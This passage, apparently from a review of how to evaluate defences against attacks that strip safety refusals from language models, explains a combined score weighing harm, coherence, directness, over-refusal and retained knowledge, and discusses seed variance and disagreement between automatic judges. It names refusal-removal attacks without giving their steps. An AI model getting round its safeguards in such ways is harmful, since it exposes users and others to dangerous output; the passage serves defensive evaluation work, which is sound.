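It would also use several methods and report the worst result beside the average. Brugere and colleagues do both in a comparison of seven defences on eight models, and combine the results in one score:

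$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence}, \text{directness}, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{knowledge after}}{\text{knowledge before}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The last part of the score compares general-knowledge results with and without the defence. When the researchers used the worst result instead of average harm, their own defence's score fell by 7%, compared with an average fall of 36%.

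The other parts of the score help identify defences that look safe because they have damaged the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Truong's alias method had a slightly lower average harm score than Brugere and colleagues' defence (0.06 compared with 0.08). But with the alias method, only about 53% of the model's answers were direct, and its general-knowledge score fell from 78% to 66%. The combined score was 0.42 for the alias method, 0.86 for Brugere and colleagues' defence and 0.47 for the original model.

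The alias method also shows why a test needs more than one training run. Brugere and colleagues applied each defence three times with different random seeds, and ran most of the attacks three times on each resulting model. The combined score for the alias method had a standard error of 0.197, compared with 0.016 for their own method. A developer who had run the alias method only once could have reported a much better or worse result.

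Finally, people need to check the automatic judge's ratings. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), four automatic judges all agreed on only 72.8% of prompts. One rated 96% of an undefended model's answers under attack as harmful, and another rated 78% as harmful. Without human labels, we can't tell which was more accurate. A developer could have people label a sample of answers, as Agnihotri and colleagues did, and include answers from each removal method as well as broken or evasive ones.
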